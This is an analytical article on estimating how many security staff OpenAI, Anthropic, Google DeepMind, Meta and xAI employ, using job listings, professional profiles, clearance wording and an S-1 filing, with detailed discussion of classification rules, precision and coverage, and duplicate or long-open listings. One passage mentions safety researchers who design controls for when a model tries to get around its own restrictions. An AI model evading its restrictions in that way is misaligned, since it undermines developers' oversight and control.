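# Estimating the size of frontier AI companies' security teams from job postings and professional profiles

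## What outsiders try to count and what they can see

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The five that matter here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Each needs people to keep intruders out of its computers, protect its research and guard its offices. The companies rarely say how many such people they have, and no disclosure rule appears to require them to. Outsiders have to estimate the number, mostly from job postings and employees' profiles on networking sites such as LinkedIn.

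Outsiders want to estimate the size of these security teams largely because of the model weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that determines how a model behaves. Someone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it and without the restrictions the developer placed on its use. Outsiders cannot easily see what a developer spends to prevent this, because security budgets are private, and they can seldom check a company's description of its own safeguards. Staff are easier to count, because companies advertise jobs and many employees state publicly where they work. A headcount is therefore one of the few signs of security spending that anyone can collect without the company's help.

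Headcount is a rough sign of how strong a company's security is. Thirty engineers who redesign how researchers access the model weights may improve security more than a hundred who answer alerts, and a company can buy software or outside services instead of hiring. A change over time within one company, or a large gap between two similar companies, is probably more informative than a single total.

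### Who belongs in the total

Security staff here are employees whose main job is to protect the company's models, systems, data, premises or people. This definition excludes guards and consultants on another firm's payroll. It also excludes employees who do a little security work alongside their main job, such as a research engineer who reviews access requests for an hour a week, although a careful company may get much of its protection from people like that. It includes staff who manage door badges or investigate threats against executives, few of whom have an engineering title.

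Which jobs count towards the total depends on how the definition is worded, as three examples show. A security engineer builds and maintains defences such as login systems, network monitoring and the encryption of stored weights, and counts under any sensible definition. An abuse investigator looks for customers who use the company's products for fraud or to write malicious software. The working definition leaves this job out because it mainly protects the public, but the same investigator may also trace accounts that query a model in bulk to train a copy of it, which does protect the model. An AI safety researcher studies whether models behave as their developers intend and how to make them do so. The definition leaves this job out too, though some safety researchers design controls for when a model tries to get around its own restrictions, which is a lot like security engineering.

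A hypothetical company with 100 security engineers, 60 abuse investigators and 90 safety researchers has 100 security staff under the working definition, 160 if the investigators are included, and 250 if the researchers are included too. All three counts are correct, but a reader who sees only the totals could think the team had more than doubled.

Published counts often combine safety and security staff, or don't say how they separate the two. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) made what she called a rough estimate of how AI companies divide their staff. She wrote that the people focused on making the technology safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that investment in "safety-oriented roles" looked like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. She treated staffing as a sign of where the money goes,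 as people do with security headcounts. But her total cannot serve as a count of security staff, because "safety-oriented roles" most naturally means safety researchers and perhaps abuse investigators, and may not include any network engineers. Companies can be just as imprecise, as when Anthropic reported that 8% of its employees did "security-adjacent" work in 2024 without defining the term.

### Stock and flow

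The stock is the number of people employed on a date. The flow is the number who join or leave over a period. One follows from the other by simple bookkeeping:

stock at the end = stock at the start + people who joined − people who left

Outsiders want to know how many security staff a company employs. A job board shows the openings the company is advertising on a given date. These suggest how many people will join the team, but are only indirect evidence of its current size.

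In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) give the example of a team with 20 open roles, which could be a large team that is growing or one that does not exist yet. If the large team has 200 people, fills all 20 jobs and loses nobody, it grows by a tenth, to 220. The new team goes from nothing to 20. A third team might have had 200 people, just lost 20, and be hiring only to return to 200. An outsider looking at the job board would see the same 20 openings in all three cases.

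One advertisement also doesn't reliably mean one job. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a single listing might produce one hire or ten, or the company might never fill it. On those figures, 20 listings could lead to anywhere from no hires to 200. Estimating team size from openings requires at least one more number, such as the usual ratio of openings to staff in teams where both are known. Without it, a rise in security listings is weak evidence of how many security people a company has, though it is decent evidence that the company wants more.

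### Five employers, and where each one ends

A count also has to define whose employees to include. This is fairly easy for OpenAI and Anthropic because each is a separate company with its own board, and its security staff will normally name it as their employer. Cloud suppliers protect part of the infrastructure these companies use, but outsiders can still identify the companies' own staff.

Anthropic recently became easier to measure in one respect, because it filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company submits to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The filing describes Anthropic as a Delaware public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees,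 generally has the authority to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

Such a filing helps with these estimates because it includes the total number of employees. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by thezvi, gives a second-hand figure of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, citing page 228 of the filing. At that size, each percentage point of staff is 53 people, so the difference between 5% and 10% of staff working in security is about 265 jobs. An outsider can't get the size of the security team from the total alone, but can use it to convert an estimated share into a number of people, or to check whether a count from profiles implies an absurd share. OpenAI may also publish its total, since Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny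 Over xAI Omissions* described OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing to sell shares to the public.

Security staff at Google DeepMind and Meta's AI groups are harder to count because each belongs to a larger company whose security department serves the whole firm. An engineer who maintains the login system that DeepMind's researchers use may be a Google employee with no mention of DeepMind in the job title. Counting only people with DeepMind in their titles would miss that engineer, but counting all of Google's security staff would include many people who protect email accounts and advertising systems. DeepMind's security team may therefore not have a single correct size.

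Denain and Hutcheson found that DeepMind's job advertisements show little about how it sells its models, because Google's sales organisation distributes Gemini, the company's main family of models. They give no figure for security roles. But if Google's central departments protect DeepMind just as its sales force sells for it, counting DeepMind's own listings will understate its protection by an amount that can't be estimated from those listings.

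xAI moved from the easy group to the hard one during 2026. SpaceX acquired it in February. According to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, explained in May that xAI would no longer be a separate company under SpaceX, and on 6 July the business announced its new name, SpaceXAI. The social network X, which xAI had bought in 2025, came under the same brand. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* (2026) adds that AI products including Grok, its chatbot, now carry the new name too. In SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), AI appears as one of three businesses, next to space launch and a "Connectivity" business built on the Starlink satellite internet service. The older name xAI, below, refers to the AI business only.

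These changes matter to anyone who searches profiles by employer. A security engineer in the AI business might now list their employer as xAI, SpaceXAI, X or SpaceX, depending on their job and when they last edited their profile. A search for "xAI" alone will miss some of these people, while a search for "SpaceX" will find more of them but also include everyone who protects rocket factories and satellites. Counts from late 2025 and late 2026 can therefore differ a lot even if the company hired nobody.

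SpaceX's stock-market listing is unlikely to make up for this, although Anthropic's partly does. SpaceX went public in June, but its filings cover a much larger business and can leave out major staffing news about the AI unit. Bloomberg Government reported that the amended registration form of 3 June did not disclose that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March. Given that omission, there is little reason to expect SpaceX to publish the number of security engineers in that unit.

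### The evidence and its two kinds of error

Outsiders work with four kinds of evidence. Listings are individual job advertisements, each with its own web address and identifier, which companies publish as data through applicant tracking systems such as Greenhouse or Ashby. Clearance wording is the part of some listings that asks for US government clearance to see classified information, at levels such as Secret or Top Secret. Profiles are pages on LinkedIn and similar sites where employees report their own title, employer and dates. Company statements are figures that the employers publish themselves, and they are scarce enough that each one deserves close attention.

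A count from any such source can include people who don't work in security and miss people who do. Precision is the share of the people or listings counted as security that really are. Coverage is the share of the real security staff that a source shows. An employee with no profile lowers the coverage of a profile search, and so, in practice, does one whose profile gives a title too general to recognise as security.

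Suppose that a search for security titles at some company finds 120 profiles. A careful reading shows that 90 of these people do security work, while the other 30 investigate abuse or sell security products to customers. Suppose also that the real team has 150 members. Precision is 90 out of 120, or 75%, and coverage is 90 out of 150, or 60%. The three numbers fit together:

real team = people counted × precision ÷ coverage = 120 × 0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 150

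Low precision inflates a count while low coverage reduces it, so the two errors can cancel. If the search had found 150 profiles, of which 90 were right, the total would have matched the real team of 150, even though it included 60 wrong people and missed 60 real members. A count can therefore match a company's own figure either because the search found the right people or because its errors cancelled.

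Precision is easier to measure than coverage. Once someone has fixed a definition of the security team, they can read through a sample of entries and count how many belong. The result depends on the definition, since an abuse investigator counts as an error under the narrow wording but not under a wider one. Coverage is much harder to measure because it requires knowing the size of the real team, which the outsider doesn't. The estimate also depends heavily on coverage. With 120 profiles and a precision of 75%, the real team has 100 members if coverage is 90%, and 225 if coverage is 40%.

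## Counting security openings on company job boards

Job listings are the easiest of the four kinds of evidence to collect, because companies publish them as data that anyone can download. To count security openings, an outsider saves a snapshot of the employer's own board, uses each listing's department, title and text to decide whether it is a security job, removes duplicates and records the date. Much of the disagreement between published counts comes from differences in what they count as a security job.

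### Taking the snapshot

The company's own job board is the best place to start, because job sites that copy listings omit some, split others into several and recategorize many. Anthropic and xAI publish their listings through Greenhouse. The newsletter article *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* took Google DeepMind's listings from Greenhouse and OpenAI's from Ashby. According to Greenhouse's technical documentation, *Job Board API*, anyone can read the listings without an API key, which is needed only to submit job applications. The data includes the total number of listings, which researchers can check against the number of records they saved.

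Anyone counting openings should save the full listings as well as the total, because companies change listings while they are open. SpaceXAI's *Application Security Engineer* (2024) dates from 14 November 2024, when the company was still called xAI, but it now lists the employer as SpaceXAI. The pay may have changed too. In July 2026 the job site hotfix.jobs gave a range of $200,000 to $340,000 for a job with the same title, while the company's own record, last updated on 27 August, gives $100,000 to $258,000. Greenhouse's public data contains only the current version of each listing, so researchers need saved copies to see what a board looked like in the past.

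Some entries on a board are not openings. Greenhouse lets companies publish "prospect posts", such as "General Application", that invite people to apply without a particular job in mind. These posts have no internal job id, so the counter can filter them out before reading anything else.

### What the records contain

Anthropic's public Greenhouse posting *Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering* (2026) describes the team the engineer will join, which identifies and ranks Anthropic's own security risks and makes sure someone deals with them.

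| Field | Value in this record | Use in a count |
|---|---|---|
| Listing id | 5250052008 | Identifies this advertisement |
| Internal job id | 4487116008 | Identifies the job behind the advertisement |
| Requisition id | 262884 | Comes from a system outside Greenhouse |
| First published | 8 June 2026 | Dates the opening |
| Updated | 21 August 2026 | Dates the latest change to the record |
| Department | Security | Gives the company's own classification |
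| Location | San Francisco, New York City, Seattle | Gives the cities in the advertisement |
| Office | San Francisco | Gives the office the company has attached to the job |

If two listings have different listing ids but the same internal job id, the company is advertising one job twice. The requisition id is meant to identify the company's internal approval to hire, but Greenhouse describes it as an arbitrary number from an external source that corresponds to nothing else in its system. Its format also varies within a single company. Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025) has the number 3446, while its *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026) has PIP-267014. An outsider can't look up either number to find out how many people Anthropic has approved to hire.

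A listing's "updated" date can change without anyone confirming that the job is still vacant. Anthropic's listings for risk engineering, application security and corporate security, and its *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026), all changed within 94 seconds on 21 August 2026. xAI's application security listing and SpaceXAI's *Infrastructure Security Engineer* (2026) changed in the same second six days later. Each company probably edited many listings at once, perhaps to change a standard paragraph. The first-published date is better evidence of when a search began.

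Counting each location as a separate opening can inflate the total. The risk engineering record names three cities but is one listing with one internal job ID. xAI's infrastructure security listing names five cities, from Austin to London, but requires applicants to live in the San Francisco Bay Area or be willing to move there. The same listing mentions work on X and on X Money, a payments service, so even a listing on the company's own job board doesn't show whether the engineer will mainly protect the AI business.

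Departments can also contain other departments. xAI files both jobs under "Information Security", which has a parent department. In Greenhouse's sample data, a parent department's own job list is empty while the department beneath it has two jobs, so someone who checked only the top level would count zero.

OpenAI's data is similar but has fewer identifiers. Ashby's *Job Postings API* lists fields for the title, department, team, main and secondary locations, employment type, full text and web link. OpenAI's *Data Center Security Engineer* (2026), which an investor reposted on its own job site, includes several of these. It describes a full-time job in the Security department, located in San Francisco, Seattle, New York or remote. The employment type separates permanent staff from interns and temporary workers, which Greenhouse's standard fields do not.

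Ashby's documented fields include neither an internal job id nor a requisition id, so anyone counting openings has to find repeats by comparing titles and texts. OpenAI lists *Security Engineer, Host Assurance* at two addresses, with the same opening paragraphs and pair of cities. Counting addresses would count this as two openings, though it is probably one. Ashby's date field records when the company last published the job, so a listing that OpenAI took down and put back could look new. The data may also include jobs hidden from the company's main list, which applicants can reach only through a direct link. A count should state whether it includes them.

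### Three ways to decide what is a security job

The quickest rule is to count every listing that the company files under Security. People who know the organisation chose that category, so the rule picks up jobs that an outsider might overlook. For example, Anthropic's *Security Development Project Specialist* will lead the development of security infrastructure for the company's new offices. The job belongs in the total because it protects premises, even though the title sounds like a software job.

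The department label can include too many jobs, though. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Security Engineer* is listed under Security, but the engineer will work on site with public-sector customers to secure their deployments of OpenAI's technology. Under the working definition, this looks more like a service to customers than protection of the company. The job could still arguably count as protecting the company, because someone could steal the model weights from a deployment that includes a copy of them.

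Someone counting openings can instead search job titles for a word such as "security". This works even on sites that show no departments, but the word may describe the product or people a job involves. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Cybersecurity Products* job involves building products for the cybersecurity market, and Anthropic lists it under product engineering. Its *Business Systems Analyst* job, whose full title ends in "Security Workforce", belongs to the business technology team.

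Reading the duties takes longer but follows the definition most closely. The duties in Anthropic's *Applied AI Architect, Cyber* (2026) are to help large customers use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to secure their own systems, although the title could also describe someone who designs Anthropic's defences. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Agent Security* is a job protecting the company itself, by building isolation and access controls for the AI agents that run on OpenAI's systems.

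Some listings are hard to classify even after reading them. Careful readers could disagree, for example, about whether security is the Business Systems Analyst's main job. Eight of the 18 duties in that listing fall under a security programme for contractors, including regular reviews of who has access to what. Six concern getting new engineers and researchers set up for work, and four involve coordinating with other teams.

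| Employer | Job | Department is Security | "Security" in title | Duties mainly protect the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Security Engineer, Agent Security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security Development Project Specialist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Forward Deployed Security Engineer | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
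| Anthropic | Business Systems Analyst - Security Workforce | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Software Engineer, Cybersecurity Products | No | Yes, within "Cybersecurity" | No |
| Anthropic | Applied AI Architect, Cyber | No | No | No |

Counting by department label gives four security jobs here, counting by keyword gives six, and counting by duties gives three or four. Most of these listings were deliberately chosen to be hard to classify, so the three rules should agree more often across a whole job board.

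A longer list gives a better idea of the size of the errors. *Anthropic Jobs*, from a site that specialises in AI security work, listed 23 openings in May 2026. Judging by the titles, about 12 were for people who protect the company, such as application security engineers and the staff who detect and respond to intrusions. The other 11 included research jobs, a policy manager, an investigator of cyber threats, a fellowship and an architect who works with customers. Searching the titles for "security" finds 15 openings, including 10 of the 12. Precision is 10 out of 15, or 67%, and coverage within this list is 10 out of 12, or 83%. The search misses two engineering managers, one for detection and response and one for governance, risk and compliance, because neither title contains the word.

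The same weakness shows up at xAI. hotfix.jobs had eight xAI listings under "Security Engineering" in July 2026. One was for an engineer who would stop Grok from generating harmful images and other media, which is product safety. The other seven were for jobs protecting the company or its platforms, but only five had "security" in the title. Searching titles for that word misses a specialist in identity and access management, who controls which employees can log in to which systems, and a compliance specialist.

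Searching the full text of listings can overcount security jobs because companies repeat standard paragraphs that contain the search terms. Both the Forward Deployed and Agent Security listings at OpenAI include a legal notice about background checks that mentions "data security obligations". If OpenAI uses that notice across its board, a search for "security" would return nearly every job, including those in sales and finance. Anthropic's standard text has the same effect on a search for "safety", since it describes the company's mission and warns applicants about scams under the words "Your safety matters to us". Greenhouse adds a board's standard introduction and ending to each job description, so anyone counting jobs has to remove them before searching.

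A sensible compromise is to collect every posting in the security department, add postings from other departments whose titles contain any of a broad set of words such as "security", "cyber", "detection" or "compliance", and then read the duties listed in all of them. The researcher can then publish one count based on the department label and another based on duties. The department count is easier for others to repeat, while the duties count is closer to what outsiders want to know.

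### What the published studies counted

Three published analyses cover AI companies' job listings in some detail, but none gives the number of security jobs open at a single company on a given date.

Denain and Hutcheson collected job listings in early March 2026 from four developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. They found that go-to-market jobs, meaning sales and the work that supports it, had grown within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. They gave no number or share for security. If their categories don't overlap, the jobs outside go-to-market and research are 57% of Anthropic's openings and 65% of OpenAI's. That remainder also includes product engineering, computing infrastructure, legal, finance and everything else, so it is far too large to be a useful upper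 limit on security's share.

Their figures suggest that OpenAI was advertising roughly 700 jobs. They counted 21 openings in its chip-design effort and put these at 3% of its listings, a rounded share that is consistent with a total between 600 and 840. They also warned that infrastructure jobs are hard to assign because they often span several products. Security engineers who work on infrastructure pose a similar problem for anyone trying to separate protection from ordinary maintenance.

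*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* comes closer to a security count but combines security with other work. Its author had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, read the career pages of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, apparently around the end of 2025, and then questioned the agent about most of the findings. The analysis assigned each of the 708 jobs one main function. The "Safety/Security" function covered AI safety, trust and safety (the teams that deal with abuse of a product) and security engineering. Anthropic had the most openings in this group. The author described OpenAI's openings in the group as traditional security rather than AI safety, so OpenAI's number would be closer to a real security count than Anthropic's, but the article doesn't include that number.

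The automated sorting also seems to have made mistakes. The article lists DeepMind as the only one of the three with openings in hardware and chips, yet it predicts an OpenAI consumer device because OpenAI was hiring camera and connectivity engineers. It also puts sales at about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI, well above the shares that Denain and Hutcheson found. Different dates or definitions of sales could explain the gap. If security openings were counted the same way, someone would need to check a sample of the classifications by hand.

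The largest of the three datasets comes from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that address major global problems. Its staff choose which jobs to list. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* explains that the organisation lists only roles that could contribute to a career in reducing the largest risks from AI, and that its data "certainly isn't a comprehensive overview" of AI jobs. The average number of AI roles it posted per month rose from 63 in 2023 to 105 in 2024, but 80,000 Hours noted that it had also become better at finding and adding them. A rise in listings therefore reflects changes in the staff's work as well as changes in hiring.

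A later analysis used 3,654 AI safety and security postings that appeared on the board between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. Of these, 645 came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The curators tag each posting with one or more skills, and 314 of the 645 (48.7%) had the information security tag. Anthropic accounted for 253 of the 645, and about 115 of those (45.5%) had the tag.

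Those percentages are much too high to apply to a whole company board. OpenAI's site had 819 jobs in August 2026, and 48.7% of that would be about 400 security openings, many times more than any job site has found. The share is high because the curators leave out most sales, finance and product jobs, which are outside their board's purpose. The tag also marks a skill rather than a team. Of the 645 postings, 129 were tagged with both information security and software engineering, and 52 with both information security and research. The 115 Anthropic postings accumulated over three years, so they don't show how many were open at any one time. The analysis is still decent evidence that the curators consider security a large part of the risk-reducing work that AI developers advertise.

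### How job sites disagree

Without a published count from the companies' own boards, the available numbers come from commercial job sites. For Anthropic in mid-2026, they range from 5 to 29. *Anthropic Jobs* listed 23 openings in May. Fast AI Jobs' *Anthropic Security Engineer Jobs* (2026) listed five on 11 June, and hotfix.jobs' *Anthropic* listed 29 under "Security Engineering" in July. Anthropic's hiring may have changed over those weeks, but the sites also count different things. Fast AI Jobs lists only security engineers, leaving out managers and compliance staff, while *Anthropic Jobs* includes researchers and customer-facing specialists.

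Sites also differ in how they list a job that is open in several cities. Ladders' *186 Job Openings at Anthropic* lists the risk engineering job three times, once each for New York, Seattle and San Francisco, and the Security Controls Assurance Lead job twice. These five listings probably represent two jobs. Fast AI Jobs lists the risk engineering job once but gives only San Francisco as its location, so a reader looking for security hiring in Seattle would miss it.

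The dates are less reliable still:

| Anthropic job | "Posted" on Fast AI Jobs | First published on Greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering | 10 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 |
| Staff+ Software Security Engineer | 1 April 2026 | 13 February 2026 |
| Staff+ Application Security Engineer | 26 May 2026 | 22 January 2025 |

A two-day delay is harmless, but someone using the job site to count new security openings in May 2026 would include one that Anthropic first published 16 months earlier. The site's dates are always later, perhaps because they show when it last picked up a change.

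Categories can also change when another site copies a listing. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* is under Security on its own page but under "Other Engineering" on an investor's job site, so a search for security jobs by category on the investor's site would miss it.

Even the total number of openings is uncertain. refresh.cv's *OpenAI* listed 577 positions in June 2026, and hotfix.jobs' *OpenAI* listed 699 in July. On 6 August, OpenAI's own job board listed 819, each with a team and a location. OpenAI may have been adding jobs quickly, but the estimate of roughly 700 for early March makes the June figure look low. If a job site captures only part of the board, its count of security jobs will probably be too low, and correcting for this requires knowing whether the missing listings are typical of the rest.

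### The latest counts for the five employers

| Employer | Board | Latest dated count of security listings | Rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ashby | 9 (21 May 2026) | Job site's list of "Security Engineer" roles | Fast AI Jobs |
| Anthropic | Greenhouse | 29 (July 2026) | Job site's "Security Engineering" category | hotfix.jobs |
| Google DeepMind | Greenhouse | | | |
| xAI | Greenhouse | 8 (July 2026), or 7 without product safety | Job site's "Security Engineering" category, checked against short job descriptions | hotfix.jobs |
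| Meta | Company careers site | | | |

The empty cells mark missing counts, and the two companies may well have security openings. The other three figures are not good enough to rank the employers. Fast AI Jobs' *OpenAI Security Engineer Jobs* (2026) includes the Forward Deployed Security Engineer, which the working definition would probably exclude. It omits the Data Center Security Engineer that OpenAI advertised in April, so either OpenAI had closed that listing by 21 May or the site missed it. Because it covers only security engineers, it also leaves out managers, compliance staff and people who protect offices. OpenAI therefore probably had more than nine security openings.

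Anthropic's 29 comes from a broader category and a later date, so the gap between the two companies may reflect how openings were counted more than how much each company was hiring. The fairest comparison is with the same site's figure for xAI. Anthropic had three to four times as many security openings as xAI in July 2026, if the site covered both boards equally well. Duplicates and long-open listings could also distort that ratio.

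A more reliable table would need one person to apply the same rule to all five boards on the same day. The public data makes this fairly easy for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. For Google DeepMind and Meta, that person would also have to sort through the parent company's listings.

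## Duplicate, long-running and unfilled listings

The number of security listings on a job board can differ from the number of people the company is trying to hire. Duplicate listings for the same job make the count too high, as do ghost jobs, which the employer doesn't currently intend to fill. The count is too low when one listing leads to several hires or the company never advertises a job. An evergreen listing, which a company keeps open for many months to collect applicants or make repeated hires, can make the count too high or too low.

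### Two listings, one job or two

OpenAI has advertised in two cities for an industrial security officer, who manages the secure buildings and staff vetting that the US government requires for classified work. *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO* is for San Francisco, and *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO, Washington DC* repeats almost every word of it. The listings represent one job if OpenAI wants one person in either city and two if it wants an officer in each, so either counting both or removing one as a duplicate could give the wrong total.

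The difference in pay between the two officer listings probably reflects location, so it doesn't show that they are for different jobs. San Francisco offers $203,000 to $275,000 and Washington $182,700 to $247,500, which is exactly 90% of the San Francisco figure at both ends. OpenAI makes the same 10% reduction within a single listing for an infrastructure security engineer, which the investor Khosla Ventures reposted on its own job site. That listing gives one range for San Francisco, Seattle and New York and a lower one for "Zone A".

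Two other details are better evidence, and they make it more likely that these are two jobs. The Washington listing requires the officer to have passed a full-scope polygraph, a broad lie-detector test, which the San Francisco listing doesn't mention. OpenAI also puts several cities in one listing when the same hire could work in any of them, as it did for the infrastructure engineer, so it presumably had a reason to list these separately.

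OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security* listing has appeared at two web addresses with the same text, pay and cities. Copies of the two pages date from 13 and 20 November 2026, so OpenAI may have taken one down and put up the other. This is almost certainly one job, but anyone counting addresses would record two, and anyone counting new listings each week would record an extra opening. Reposts on investors' sites also inflate the total if a researcher counts them along with the listings on the company's own job board.

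Anthropic usually avoids duplicates by naming several cities in one listing. Its corporate security listing, for example, covers four offices. This can lead to an undercount, because an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic wants one engineer or one for each office.

*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 752.6 million Chinese job postings, deliberately counts a description thirty times if an employer posted it in thirty cities, because it treats each posting as a separate offer to people searching in that city. That makes sense for measuring what job seekers see, but it would badly inflate an estimate of how many people a company wants to hire.

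### Matching listings to jobs

*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) started with 409,775 rows of government vacancy data and ended up with 301,454 vacancies after cleaning and removing duplicates, a fall of 26%. The cleaning included deleting dummy vacancies that staff had created to test the system, while keeping real jobs such as "test engineer". AI companies' own job boards are probably much tidier, but a file that combines several job sites may not be.

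The internal job id is the best starting point for finding duplicates on Greenhouse boards, but matching by id fails if a company creates a new internal job for each city or each rewording, because one vacancy then has several ids. An anonymous commenter on sp1982's *How long do job postings stay open?* (2026) described an employer like this, whose personnel department cancelled a posting and made a new one when a single word was changed. Matching by id is also impossible for OpenAI, whose public Ashby data has no such field, and for copies on other sites that omit the id.

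Matching by title is less reliable. In January 2026 an investor's job site listed xAI's *Security Engineer* (2026), a governance, risk and compliance post that paid $180,000 to $440,000. The same record number on that site later led to SpaceXAI's *Sr. Security Engineer*, with a slightly different list of locations and pay of $152,000 to $258,000. Matching by exact title would count two jobs where there was probably one. A program that tolerates small differences in titles would make the opposite mistake and count OpenAI's listings for a "Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security" and a "Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security" as one job. The security engineer works on controls across hardware, networks and software, while the software engineer mainly builds services such as login systems and encryption-key management.

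When postings have no shared ID, the usual way to find duplicates is to compare their full texts. *Prompt Engineer* (2025), a study of skills in AI job advertisements, turns each text into a list of word weights, with higher weights for words that are frequent in that text and rare in the others. Two lists score 1 if they have the same mix of words and 0 if they share none. The researchers plotted the scores for all pairs, saw a separate cluster above 0.95, and treated pairs above that value as duplicates. They then grouped linked postings and kept one from each group at random. If posting A matches B and B matches C, all three are grouped together even if A and C score below 0.95, so a chain of small edits can merge fairly different jobs.

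*Combining Embeddings and Domain Knowledge for Job Posting Duplicate Detection* (Engelbach, Klau and colleagues, 2024) tested how often such methods are right. Recruiting experts judged 147 pairs of advertisements for freelance IT projects, of which 74 were real duplicates and 73 only looked like duplicates. The simplest method measured how much the two texts overlapped. Only 48% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates, slightly worse than the 50% that flagging every pair would have achieved. The test was unusually hard because an earlier version of the team's own program had wrongly matched the 73 lookalikes. Many of the errors came from standard paragraphs about the company and the application process, which make unrelated jobs look alike.

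Engelbach and colleagues got much better results by comparing only the skills in each advertisement and giving rare skills more weight. Their combined score was right about 89% of the pairs it flagged and found 99% of the real duplicates. They tuned and tested it on the same 147 pairs, so it may do less well elsewhere. They also left out 29 other pairs on which the experts could not agree. One hard case they describe is an employer that wants two Java programmers for the same project, one in the office and one remote. OpenAI's two industrial security listings are very similar to this case, and a skills comparison would almost certainly merge them.

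For a few dozen security listings, someone should use text similarity to find possible duplicates, then read each pair before deleting anything. It's best to compare pay only between listings from the same date, because the pay range for a single job can change. One xAI job, for an application security engineer, has had at least three pay ranges since late 2024.

### Listings that stay open for years

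Anthropic first published its listing for a "Staff+ Application Security Engineer" on 22 January 2025, and it was still in the public data 586 days later, on 31 August 2026. A comparable xAI listing was still in SpaceXAI's data on 3 September 2026, 658 days after the company first published it.

These listings have stayed open for a long time, even for this kind of job board. *Job Listings That Stay Open for Years*, csvfirst's informal analysis of more than 200 companies that use Greenhouse, reports that listings usually close in 60 to 90 days, though a few had been open for more than 2,000. Anthropic's listing has lasted at least six times as long as usual.

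Repeated hiring is one possible explanation. Anthropic grew quickly over this period and may have hired several application security engineers through the same page. The wording fits this, since it describes "engineers" in the plural, each owning a system from start to finish. If so, counting the page as one opening understates the number of hires.

The job may also be hard to fill. Anthropic wants people who can build production software and pass a practical test in threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system), and few people can do both well. If Anthropic has been looking for one engineer since January 2025, the listing counts as one opening.

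Anthropic may instead be using the listing to collect applicants on a standing basis, rather than to fill a particular vacancy. Counting it would then add a job that doesn't exist. The listing's internal job ID is some evidence against this, because Greenhouse's prospect posts don't have one, but a company could still use an ordinary listing to build a pool of applicants.

Anthropic has also revised the listing, which now mentions security features of Claude Code, a product Anthropic released only in February 2025. The revision makes a forgotten advertisement unlikely, but an employer would have reason to update the page under any of the three explanations.

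Evidence from outside the record could distinguish these explanations. If professional profiles with start dates showed that several people with application security titles joined Anthropic after January 2025, repeated hiring would be much more likely. If nobody joined, the remaining explanations would be a hard search or a pool, and applicants' accounts of their interviews might help show which. Regular snapshots of the board would show whether the listing ever disappeared for a few weeks, as it might after a hire. The open-ended deadline doesn't help, because Anthropic also accepts applications "on a rolling basis" for its corporate security job, which it had published only the day before its August update.

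An evergreen listing also distorts measures of change. It adds the same amount to the number of openings in every monthly snapshot. A count of new listings includes it only once, in January 2025, even if Anthropic has hired through it every few months since.

### Misleading dates and employers

The bulk updates of August 2026 don't show whether an old listing is still active. Anthropic's look automatic, because the update times rise in the order of the listing ids, as they would if a program worked through the whole board. Anthropic's *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026), for example, falls between the software security and corporate security listings. The corporate security listing was updated too, although it had been online for only 16 hours and didn't need to be checked for staleness.

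A researcher who kept only recently updated listings to remove dead ones would therefore have kept all of these, including any that were dead. Job sites can also give old listings new dates, as Fast AI Jobs did when it dated Anthropic's January 2025 listing to May 2026. On 5 June 2026, the job site Jobera showed the long-running SpaceXAI listing as active for 71 days, because it had first recorded the listing that March, but the listing was actually 568 days old. Another site, Simplify, dated the same job to 15 November 2024, only a day late, so researchers can sometimes use an older copy of a listing to correct the date on a newer one.

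SeekerScore's *How Long a Posting Stays Open Depends on the Platform* (2026) describes the company's attempt to name employers with ghost jobs, using more than 445,000 listings. The company gave up when it found that a listing's apparent age depended on how often it rechecked each source. Among older postings on Ashby and two similar systems, at least 99.6% closed within 60 days. On Workday, another recruiting system, 69.6% were still marked active after 60 days. The Ashby figure may not hold for OpenAI, since Khosla Ventures' site dates its copy of the infrastructure listing to more than six months ago, but the investor may have kept the copy after OpenAI closed the job.

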